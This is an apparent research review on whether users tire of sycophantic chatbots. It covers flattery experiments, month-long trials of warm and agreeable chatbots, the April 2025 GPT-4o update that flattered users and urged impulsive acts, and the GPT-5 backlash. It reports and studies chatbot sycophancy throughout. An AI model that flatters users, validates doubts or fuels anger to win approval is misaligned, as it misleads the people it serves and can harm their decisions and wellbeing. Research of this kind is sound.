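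The type of sycophancy may matter as much as the amount, since people might enjoy having their views confirmed but still be put off by compliments. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) varied agreement and compliments separately in an experiment with 224 people. According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, participants discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either kept a consistent position or adapted it to theirs, and either complimented them or kept a neutral tone.

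Adapting to the user's view made the chatbot seem more authentic and trustworthy when its tone was neutral, but had the opposite effect when it also paid compliments. The University of Florida reports that participants became more skeptical because the conversation started to feel like flattery. When the chatbot came around to their opinion, participants may have thought their argument was good, but the added compliments may have made it seem to be trying to please them.

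Cheng and colleagues found a faint sign of something similar in their first imagined-quarrel experiment, in which they had half of the replies rewritten in the casual tone of a close friend. The warmer tone made no detectable difference to the replies' rated quality or people's willingness to return, so the preference for affirmation didn't depend on it. But the affirming reply's advantage in moral trust, which covers qualities such as truthfulness and goodwill, was 0.57 points smaller when the tone was warm. The 95% interval for this difference almost includes zero, and a warm tone is not the same as praise.

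Other results are consistent with a distaste for overt praise but don't establish it. In the choice among three chatbots, participants preferred the affirming one, which hadn't been instructed to be warmer than the others. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly disliked a chatbot that was both more agreeable and more flattering than the ordinary one, so either quality could be responsible.

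Sun and Wang provide the most direct evidence, but their study covered a single topic and had only about 56 people per version of the chatbot. They also measured trust rather than choice, and someone may distrust a flatterer but still enjoy the conversation. An experiment could settle whether people choose flattery by offering them the same advice with and without a compliment and asking which version they prefer. It would also need compliments of different strengths, because "Good question" and "You have an extraordinary mind" might get different reactions.

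### Why these results do not form a trend

The 2025 preprint compared a sycophantic chatbot with a condemning one, and sycophancy raised quality ratings by 9%. Conlon and Schwardmann's 2026 experiment compared it with an ordinary chatbot, and sycophancy lowered usefulness ratings by about 2%. The different comparisons may explain the drop, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people have come to like sycophancy less. When people chose among three chatbots in early 2026, around the same time as Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, most still picked the affirming one.

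Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the preference for affirming replies varied with experience of AI. They asked participants how many AI models they had heard of, how often they used AI and for how many purposes. The preference remained after they adjusted for these answers, and they detected no difference in its strength between more and less experienced people.

This is weak evidence that experience makes no difference. If you split the live-chat participants equally into heavier and lighter users, the 95% interval for the difference between their preferences would extend about 0.4 points either side of the estimate. The average preference was only 0.46 points, so heavy users could have a much weaker preference without the experiment detecting it. People who like being affirmed may also use chatbots more, which could hide any tendency to tire of affirmation with experience.

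Conlon and Schwardmann's participants who used AI at least weekly found the conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful than the others did, but this only means they liked the chatbots more in general. The same data could show whether these frequent users disliked the extra sycophancy more than the others did.

To see whether the chatbots themselves had become more sycophantic, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. They had a language model count the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each reply. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. The estimated slope is slightly upward, but chance alone would produce one at least that steep about 14% of the time.

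About a quarter of the replies contained no arguments on either side. Conlon and Schwardmann counted these as evenly balanced, which can make models look more alike than they are. But ratings of how much the models flattered and agreed with users also showed no significant trend, which makes it less likely that a steady rise in sycophancy has changed what raters read since 2024. The messages, however, concerned economic decisions rather than quarrels or personal work, and the test wouldn't detect a short-lived change such as the GPT-4o update.

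Some of the materials for a proper comparison over time already exist. Cheng and colleagues published the sixteen replies from their first imagined-quarrel experiment. Each of the four quarrels has an affirming and a disapproving reply, both written in a neutral and a warm tone. In a few years, researchers could show these replies to a similar group and ask the same questions about quality and trust. If they also saved an ordinary chatbot's reply to each quarrel now, they could find out whether people had come to dislike affirmation itself or had only become more tolerant of criticism.

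## Does praise lose its effect with repeated use?

In most experiments on sycophancy preference, such as those by Cheng and colleagues, people rated a chatbot after a single conversation. Someone who enjoys hearing that a plan is brilliant may feel differently after the chatbot has said so about twenty plans. In one of two longer trials, people found a warm chatbot slightly less engaging over a month, yet grew sadder about parting from it. In the other, a sycophantic chatbot remained more popular than a neutral one for three weeks. Neither trial varied compliments separately from the chatbot's other behavior, so it remains unknown how quickly people tire of overt praise.

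### Why praise might wear off or become hard to do without

A compliment carries information only if poor work is less likely to earn it. Suppose a writer thinks a draft is as likely to be good as poor, and shows it to a teacher who praises 80% of good drafts and 20% of poor ones. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the draft is good once the writer has heard the praise:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{praise})}{P(\text{poor}\mid\text{praise})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{poor})}\times\frac{P(\text{praise}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{praise}\mid\text{poor})}$$

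If a draft has a 50% chance of being good, praise from a teacher who praises 80% of good drafts and 20% of weak ones raises that chance to 80%. Praise from a chatbot that praises 95% of drafts, whether good or weak, leaves it at 50%. New users may assume that a chatbot is as selective as a teacher, and learn otherwise only when it praises something they know to be weak. According to psychological research that Vennemeyer and colleagues draw on, praise helps people only when they think they deserve it.

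Praise that carries no information can still be pleasant. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or plain feedback. The flattery group knew the compliments had nothing to do with how well they did. They still reported a better mood and a higher opinion of the computer than the plain-feedback group did, much like the people who received sincere praise. With about fourteen people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between flattery and sincere praise. It also tested people's first reaction, which may not last.

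Users might also come to resent praise. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, describe how people learn the goals and tactics of those who try to persuade them, and use that knowledge to cope with persuasion. A shopper who realizes why a sales assistant calls every coat perfect may trust that assistant less than one who says nothing. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2013) describes experiments in which people said they would spend more after reading a slogan that promoted saving. This resistance to the slogan weakened when the researchers drew people's attention to its creativity.

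A chatbot's compliments could backfire in the same way, but only if users see them as a tactic. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that users generally don't. That could change as more people learn that companies train chatbots on their users' ratings.

Users may also get used to praise and miss it when it stops. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that people who constantly receive sycophantic praise may accept it more readily and disregard feedback that contradicts it. Adaptation-level theory suggests that a plain answer could begin to feel cold because people would judge it against all the friendly ones they have read.

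These predictions differ on how the gap between ratings of flattering and plain answers should change. If users merely learn that praise carries no information, the score of a flattering answer should fall towards that of a plain one. If they resent the tactic, it should fall below the plain answer's score. But if they come to expect praise, plain answers should lose points too, and the preference for flattery could persist long after compliments stop giving pleasure. Researchers therefore need to track ratings of both kinds of answer.

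### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested repeated exposure to warmth in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Nearly 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled its warmth with a steering vector, a pattern they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. Each person had one of five settings throughout, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). The warm chatbots joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. Half of the participants discussed their own lives, and the others debated British politics.

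After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points over nineteen sessions, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6 points. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from higher ratings of the cold chatbots.

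The fall is small, and the warm chatbots still had higher ratings than the cold ones at the end, so there is little sign that these people came to dislike warmth. The rise for the cold chatbots doesn't disprove the idea that people miss warmth when it stops, because the people rating them had never used a warm one in the trial.

The warm chatbots were rated about as helpful as the cold ones on average (0.2 points higher), and the difference stayed stable over the month. A company that only asked users whether an answer had helped them would have missed the warm chatbots' fading appeal.

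Warmth and sycophancy increased together in this model. It scored 36.9% on an automated test of sycophancy at a setting slightly colder than the coldest one participants used, and 88.6% at a setting slightly warmer than the warmest. People with a warm chatbot therefore probably got more agreement as well as more jokes and professed feelings, and they could have tired of any of these. The experiments also ran from April to June 2025, so news of the GPT-4o update could have made some participants warier of a friendly chatbot.

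Conlon and Schwardmann suggested that liking for validation peaks at a moderate dose. Kirk and colleagues tested five settings and found this pattern for warmth. The chatbot set to +0.5 was the most engaging, and the one set to +1 was less so. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as a setting of +0.28. Making such a model somewhat warmer might please users more, but making it much warmer probably would not.

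### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a trial that varied agreement more directly, run in early 2026 with 1,364 people in the United States. Some talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in twelve sessions over three weeks, and a control group had no chatbot. The conversations were about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or going without sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

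After each session, people rated how well the chatbot understood them, how helpful the conversation was, how they felt, how certain they were and whether they would act on the advice. The sycophantic chatbot consistently scored higher than the neutral one on all of these except certainty. Ratings for feeling understood rose slightly over the three weeks with both chatbots, and faster with the sycophantic one. The other ratings stayed level or slipped a little. People evidently didn't tire of being agreed with over twelve conversations.

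These results seem to conflict with those of Kirk and colleagues, whose participants felt less understood each week, particularly by the warm chatbots. The trials differed in several ways that could explain this, but nobody has tested which ones matter. A chatbot that sides with the user on a new problem each time says something new, while claims of friendship may seem insincere by the fourth week. Kirk and colleagues also used an older open-weight model, included political debates, and combined feeling understood with feeling connected to the chatbot.

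Ratings can also drift for reasons unrelated to flattery. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. The 992 people in the analysis felt closer to it each day and found it more competent and useful, whether or not it knew anything about them. Their ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change. About a tenth of those who started dropped out, and they might have rated it lower. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) cites an earlier three-week study in which people liked a chatbot less after every conversation. Because ratings can drift in either direction, a rise or fall in one chatbot's ratings is weak evidence about the effect of praise unless a less flattering chatbot's ratings move differently.

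The three-week trial gives some support to the idea that people come to expect validation. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 for the neutral chatbot. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. In another study from the same series, 592 people discussed a problem once with a chatbot, then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood.

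This could be the start of a dependence on agreement, but the evidence is thin. The sycophantic group was more inclined to ask the chatbot for advice rather than friends or family. That difference appeared early and then held steady, so it doesn't seem to reflect a growing desire for agreement. More importantly, the researchers never switched anyone from the sycophantic chatbot to the neutral one, which would have shown whether people missed the agreement. In another of the studies, 228 people said that having their strengths recognized mattered more to them when it came from someone close than from an AI, so the chatbot may have given people something they hadn't gone to it for.

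### Enjoying a chatbot and going back to it

Users can rate a chatbot's answers lower without using it less. Someone may find its compliments more tiresome every month but still open it daily because it fixes their spreadsheets. Another user may give it top ratings and never return. Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to repeat it. The two usually rise and fall together, but people can keep checking their phones long after they stop enjoying it.

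Kirk and colleagues found signs of such a split. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Their ratings rose by an average of 1.9 points out of 100 per week, and faster for people with a warmer chatbot, even as they found that chatbot less engaging. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm chatbot were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one, after adjustment for their inclination at the start. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later.

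Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. This could reflect dependence, but some people may have been sorry to see a pleasant paid routine end. Kirk and colleagues also tracked each participant separately and found that 23.0% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. About a quarter of people would show that combination if liking and wanting rose or fell at random, so the figure isn't alarming by itself. The comparison between chatbots is more informative, because about one more person developed this pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

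To avoid relying only on what people reported, Kirk and colleagues let them say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took extra time, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, although the researchers had not assigned people to the long and short studies at random. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness. People with the coldest chatbot also said goodbye fairly often, and 15.8% of them felt worse for it.

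People can also come to want something more without enjoying it more. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), talking about emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human next time, even when they hadn't chosen the AI initially and found it no better. However, they made this choice immediately after the conversation, so the effect could have been short-lived.

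People may behave quite differently once they are no longer paid to return. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked to a companion chatbot every day and others played word games. Of the 65 chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey, only 14 had kept using the chatbot after the study, compared with 40 of the 65 players who had kept playing. By the time of the survey, six people were still using the chatbot and about 26 were still playing. Word games and chatbots differ in too many ways for this comparison to test the effect of warmth or praise, but it gives some reason to doubt that a few weeks with a friendly chatbot will turn most people into habitual users.

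Users who dislike praise may also stop using the chatbot, which changes who is left to rate its answers. Suppose compliments annoy a third of users so much that they leave, and the rest like them slightly less each month. The average rating of flattering answers could then rise even though every user has come to like flattery less, because the users who gave the lowest scores have left.

### Thirty years of computers with manners

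No experiment has followed the same people's response to flattering computers over decades. The closest long-term evidence concerns politeness. In 1994 Clifford Nass, who co-authored the flattery experiment, and his colleagues had students learn facts from a computer, which then tested them and praised its own teaching. The students rated the computer an average of 5.6 when they answered on the same machine and 4.5 when they answered on an identical one in another room, as if they were being polite to it. Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves argued that people react this way automatically, regardless of their experience with computers, because human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially.

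Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people and found no such politeness. The average rating was 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a machine as a social being only while it is new to them, and that they may stop treating chatbots this way within a generation. If so, compliments from a chatbot might come to matter very little.

A failed replication can't show that anyone's social reaction to computers wore off, though it can disprove the claim that everyone always has one. The original study had only ten people in each group, so its effect may have been partly luck. Heyselaar also acknowledges that the newer participants may have been polite on both machines because they assumed that networked computers share their data. The averages fit that explanation rather well. If people had stopped being polite, the rating on the same machine should have dropped,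 but it didn't change, and the rating on the other machine rose. However, the two studies tested different students in different countries, so comparing their averages can only be suggestive.

Even if the change is real, it is a change between generations. Heyselaar's participants were 22.7 years old on average, so nearly all of them were born after the first experiment. They did not start out polite to desktop computers and then lose interest, but may have learned as children that computers have no feelings to hurt. Heyselaar also notes that each of the other social reactions to computers would need its own replication, and the response to flattery is one of them. A person who feels no duty to be kind to a computer might still enjoy its praise.

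*Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* supports the view that upbringing matters. Adults aged 18 to 29 no longer responded to computers as social beings, while people aged 43 to 51 still did. The researchers attribute this to familiarity and desensitization among the young. But if exposure alone removed the response, the older group should have lost it first, since many people in their forties have used computers for longer than a 20-year-old has been alive.

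## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the backlashes that followed

People may tire of a chatbot's compliments over weeks of use. A scandal could change their tastes faster, because millions of people would learn at once that chatbots flatter them and that companies train chatbots on users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o within days because users objected so strongly. But when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August, users demanded it back, many because they missed its warmth. Neither reaction shows whether raters in general came to like flattery less.

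### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company promised "subtle changes" that would make GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations. OpenAI acknowledged on 2 May that the new version had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

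The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that an answer went wrong, but they can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI had also found that the chatbot's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

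Before the launch, the update did well in automated evaluations and in OpenAI's usual A/B tests with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the favorable results, despite the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised that such impressions could block future launches.

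The testers read chatbot answers for a living, so their unease fits the idea that experienced readers notice things ordinary users miss. This is only weak evidence, because OpenAI doesn't say how many testers noticed anything or how many thought the model was fine.

### How a well-liked update can cause an outcry

OpenAI's two posts about the episode contain no figures from the A/B tests, so nobody outside the company knows how much users liked the update. It could have clearly won the tests and still caused a public outcry, because a few bad answers can cause one while barely changing the average result.

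Suppose that an update makes 199 of every 200 answers slightly more pleasant, which raises their approval rate by 1 point. The remaining answer is so gushing that its approval rate falls by 50 points. The average change in approval is

$$0.995 \times 1 - 0.005 \times 50 \approx 0.75$$

points, so the test favors the update. But someone who reads 60 answers over a weekend has a 26% chance of meeting at least one gushing answer, because $1 - 0.995^{60} \approx 0.26$. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, the company put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If each of them read a single answer, 2.5 million of those answers would be gushing, and a few hundred screenshots would be enough to embarrass the company.

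Someone who sees a screenshot also judges the flattery differently from the person who received it. The viewer sees a compliment to a stranger, who probably chose it because it was absurd, with a caption explaining what is wrong with it. The person being flattered may not notice the flattery, much as Cheng and colleagues' participants often described an affirming chatbot as objective.

The people who liked the update and those who hated it may also have been different people. A side-by-side comparison records which answer someone prefers but usually not how strongly. If 60% of users slightly prefer the new version and 40% strongly dislike it, the new version wins but still annoys millions of people. OpenAI made a related point in its first post, saying that a single default personality couldn't suit 500 million people.

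In the same post, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing on short-term feedback and neglecting how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Some of the anger probably came from people who had noticed that the chatbot praised everything, since a heavy user could have read dozens of answers by that Sunday. The outcry came within days, so the slow loss of appeal that Kirk and colleagues measured over a month can't explain much of it. OpenAI could learn more by comparing how the same users rated their first and fiftieth answers from the update, but neither post includes such a comparison.

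### In August, users wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT after the rollback, until OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The blogger Simon Willison pointed out that OpenAI gave no notice period. As soon as an account received GPT-5, it lost the older models, and old conversations opened in the new one. According to Willison (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon told Reddit users that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was back for all paying users.

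Many users missed the way GPT-4o talked to them. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. A Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of reactions in Japanese and English, described crying all morning over the loss of a friend. But an English-speaking user in the same study complained that the new model reasoned badly and contradicted itself.

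Users had good reasons to complain that had nothing to do with warmth. GPT-5 used an automatic switch to choose which model answered each question, and Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, described this switch as central to the backlash. Altman said the switch had broken for part of a day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5*.

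In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the topics of 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. In the week after GPT-5's launch, 1,332 of the 4,898 posts (27.2%) complained about the new version, the removal of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 406 of these complaints (30.5%) involved emotional engagement, such as treating ChatGPT as a therapist or companion. By comparison, an OpenAI study had found that just under 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues.

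Dai and colleagues take this gap as some evidence that emotional use matters more to people than its share of messages suggests. That seems right, but it doesn't mean emotionally attached users are common, since a person who loses a companion has much more reason to post than one whose spreadsheet formulas now come from a different model. The 30.5% is also a minimum, because some emotional complaints may not have been labeled as emotional.

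Other studies also found that users complained of both emotional and practical losses. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from twenty Reddit forums and compared the 46 days before each OpenAI release with the 46 days after it. Around the launch of GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 points. Posters complained of losing a familiar companion and of broken routines for writing and coding. Rahimzadeh and colleagues note a similar conclusion in Huiqian Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), which used about 1,500 posts on X and traced the anger to people's practical dependence on GPT-4o as well as their attachment to it.

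One person could easily have objected to the April update and, without contradiction, wanted GPT-4o back in August, because the GPT-4o that users wanted back was the familiar model without that update. If people prefer a moderate amount of validation, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, the update may have given too much and GPT-5 too little, and tastes need not have changed between April and August.

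To test this idea, researchers would have to measure how warm the models really were. Users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports finding no earlier published study that tested such claims.

### OpenAI keeps adjusting the tone

OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal. The company added small touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. One user complained in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, that "Great question!" was appearing in answers where it hadn't before.

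On 14 October, Altman promised a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o, but would act like a friend or use a lot of emoji only if the user wanted that (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). GPT-5.1 followed in November with a more conversational tone and more personalities to choose from, including "Friendly", "Efficient" and "Candid" (Axios, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer*, 2025). The mood on Reddit partly recovered. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute this mainly to fewer complaints about GPT-5, and found little new enthusiasm.

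OpenAI continued to adjust the tone in 2026. It made its standard quick-answering model more conversational in January and more "measured and grounded" in February. In March it cut back on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", and in May it reduced the number of overly long or bullet-heavy answers. Voters on Compar:IA, however, still tend to choose longer answers with more bold text. OpenAI may have seen signs in its own data that ChatGPT users had tired of such answers. But the release notes give no ratings, and long answers also cost more to produce, so the May change is weak evidence about taste.

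OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 13 February 2026, though business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it inside their customized chatbots until 3 April (OpenAI, 2026). In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company explained that it had restored the model in August 2025 because some paying subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. By January, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

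The retirement provoked another protest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users objected partly because the newer model seemed cold by comparison. In mid-March, TechRadar wrote that their anger had never fully gone away.

Even 0.1% of 500 million people is still half a million, easily enough for a loud campaign. The percentage is also a poor measure of how many people liked GPT-4o's style. Since August, only paying users had been able to select the model, and they had to choose it over newer ones that might do their work better. Someone could miss GPT-4o's warmth and still use GPT-5.2 for its accuracy. Others may have found enough warmth in the new personality settings.

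### Who complains

A small group can dominate a forum. If 2% of users are angry about a change, and each is fifty times as likely to post as a contented user, the angry users will write about half of all posts. A researcher who read only the forum might conclude that ChatGPT's users were evenly divided.

Dai and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. Most people who post on Reddit's ChatGPT forum do so only once, and first-time posters write about half of each day's posts. A change in the forum's mood over the years could therefore come entirely from new people with different tastes.

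Some users are also more likely than others to object when a model changes. Dai and colleagues found that 6.6% of posts about companionship with ChatGPT complained of a recent drop in quality, compared with 3.0% of all posts and 1.0% of posts about using it for therapy. Posts about companionship and therapy had both become more frequent since GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, almost a year before the flattery scandal. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, a growing group of posters had become attached to it. The growth of that group may explain the size of the backlash better than any change in how the average rater felt about warmth.

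Reddit sentiment over a longer period doesn't show a general weariness with chatbots either. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. For Anthropic's models, the negative share fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, while the positive share rose from about 20% to 35%. The most favorable reaction to any release came when Anthropic launched Claude 4 with wide access to Claude Code, its programming tool. Posters were judging prices, outages and usefulness as well as prose, so these percentages don't measure taste in answer style.

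### Looking for a before and after

People had more opportunity to learn about AI flattery after April 2025, the month to which Dai and colleagues date GPT-4o's entry into public debate. They also found that, among posts using the word "bot" or "chatbot", the share discussing chatbots' psychological effects on people rose from 1% in January 2023 to 24% in November 2025, which suggests growing concern. But posts with these words had become much rarer, and such discussion remained a small part of the forum as a whole. The effects discussed also go well beyond flattery, and two endpoints can't show whether concern jumped in April 2025 or had been growing steadily.

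Knowing about the scandal doesn't mean a user will notice flattery in their own conversations. Someone who laughed at the screenshots in April may still have taken a chatbot's praise of their business plan as a fair assessment in June.

None of the studies described here had comparable groups of people rate the same flattering answers before and after the episode, or surveyed the public about sycophancy at both times. The Reddit studies are no substitute, because they show what people chose to write about, not how they would rate a given answer.

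Arena votes might help a little to show whether the scandal changed raters' taste for flattery. LMArena's 140,000 published conversations from 2025 begin a week before the rollout. If they are spread evenly over their 100 days, about 10,000 fall in that week. If one in ten of those compares a clearly flattering answer with a plainer one, the flattering answers' share of about 1,000 votes would have a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points. An analyst would probably detect a fall from 55% to 50% after the scandal, but could not distinguish a fall of 1 or 2 points from chance.

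The analyst would also have to compare only frozen models, because developers reacted to the episode too. OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. By that autumn, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a growing number of companies seemed to be making their chatbots more human-like and friendly again. Votes on the models current at the time would reflect both these changes and any change in the voters.

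In March 2026, the press widely covered Cheng and colleagues' experiments, published in Science. Again, none of the surveys described here asked people about sycophancy both before and after the coverage, so they provide no evidence that it changed users' stated attitudes. Both Reddit datasets end in late 2025. Conlon and Schwardmann ran their experiment in March 2026, but they did not design it to compare people who had seen the coverage with people who hadn't.

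Dai and colleagues maintain a website that tracks the ChatGPT forum daily, so someone could check whether complaints about flattery became more common that spring. The cause of any increase would be hard to identify because, in the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, revised its tone and retired GPT-5.1, and TechRadar reported a campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions over the company's deal with the Pentagon. An experiment could isolate the effect of the coverage by giving one of the articles to a random half of the raters and asking all of them to judge the same saved answers immediately and again a few months later.

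## How changing tastes distort measurements of sycophancy preference

Researchers who repeated a flattery experiment after a few years could easily mistake some other change for a change in taste. Existing data offer an example. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much answers agreed with the user in three collections of human choices. The share of comparisons won by the more agreeable answer exceeded the share won by the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points among Anthropic's crowdworkers, 8.6 among Chatbot Arena's voters and 1.5 among Community Alignment's annotators, who came from five countries.

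Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the differences between these collections to who judges, which examples they see and what kind of judgment they have to make. The crowdworkers had to judge as if they had written the requests, arena voters judged answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment was created to study diverse values. The differences can look like raters losing their taste for agreement over time because the papers that introduced the collections date from 2022, 2024 and 2026.

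Even a study that kept its method the same could go wrong in five ways.

| What changes | Effect on the measured preference for flattery | Sign that this has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' general standards rise | Flattering answers get lower scores | Plain answers lose points too |
| The "neutral" answer becomes warmer or colder | Usually falls if it becomes warmer and rises if it becomes colder | Raters still judge the original pair of answers as before |
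| The flattering answer's style becomes dated | Falls | Plain answers in the same style lose as much |
| Publicity helps raters guess the study's aim | Usually falls | Ratings fall further than actual use |
| Different people do the rating | Rises or falls | Returning raters answer as before |

### Higher standards

When raters' standards rise, the difference between their scores for a flattering answer and a plain one is a better measure of their taste for flattery than either score alone. But even the difference can mislead when ratings are binary, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

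In a hypothetical example, raters' scores out of 10 follow bell curves centered on 6 for a flattering answer and 5 for a plain one, both with a standard deviation of 2. If raters approve of any answer they score at least 5, then 69% approve of the flattering answer and 50% of the plain one, a gap of 19 points. If they later require an 8, the approval rates drop to 16% and 7%, and the gap to 9 points. The preference for flattery seems to have halved, although every rater would still give the same scores. Dividing the flattering answer's approval rate by the plain one's would instead suggest that the preference had grown, because the ratio rises from 1.4 to 2.4. Converting the percentages back into distances on the bell curve avoids both mistakes, since the two answers are half a standard deviation apart at both dates.

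A more general remedy, much like Chen and colleagues' correction with frozen models, is to mix the same saved answers into every wave and subtract any change in the saved answers' ratings from the change in the other answers' ratings.

In a study of flattery, the reference answers should not flatter the user. If they did and raters had grown tired of flattery, subtracting the decline in the reference answers' ratings would remove the change the researchers wanted to measure. The questions also need answers that stay correct, so a question about poaching an egg is safer than one about the best laptop.

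People may also come to use the questions differently in questionnaires such as *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. Psychologists say a questionnaire has measurement invariance when answers reflect the underlying opinion in the same way at each date. Metric invariance means that each question tracks the opinion as closely as before. When it fails, some questions can have a different meaning for different groups, according to *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), a study of problematic chatbot use. Scalar invariance is stricter and also requires people with the same opinion to give the same answer on average.

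*Talk2AI* (2026) ran these tests on two questionnaires that 770 people answered in four waves of a study of conversations with AI. Both questionnaires reached scalar invariance, which supports comparing their scores across waves. A scale of perceived sycophancy would need the same tests. If "flattering" came to sound harsher while "agreeable" did not, the tests would probably reveal it. But if raters became stricter on every question by the same amount, the scale would pass and the shift would look like a change of opinion, so researchers would still need reference answers.

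### A different idea of neutral

People's measured preference for a flattering chatbot can change because the ordinary chatbot it is compared with has changed. Suppose again that people's ideal level of sycophancy is 6 on a ten-point scale, and that the researchers' flattering chatbot stays at 8. In the first wave, the ordinary chatbot is at 3, so people prefer the flattering one, which is closer to their ideal. By the second wave, developers have made ordinary chatbots warmer, and the new one is at 5. People now prefer the ordinary chatbot, though their ideal is still 6.

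Such a change could happen quickly, given that OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's tone several times in early 2026. Experiments that use an ordinary chatbot for comparison, such as Conlon and Schwardmann's, are especially vulnerable. Researchers can avoid the problem by saving the comparison texts. If they also include a current chatbot's answer, they can test both whether tastes have changed and whether people want more flattery than they now get.

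Live conversations are harder to preserve, because a chatbot's replies depend on what the participant writes. Researchers would have to keep the model and its instructions. They can do this with an open-weight model, but a company can withdraw a model that only it can run. They would also have to access the model in the same way. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) warns that a model's sycophancy can depend on whether people use the chatbot's own interface or the one for programmers.

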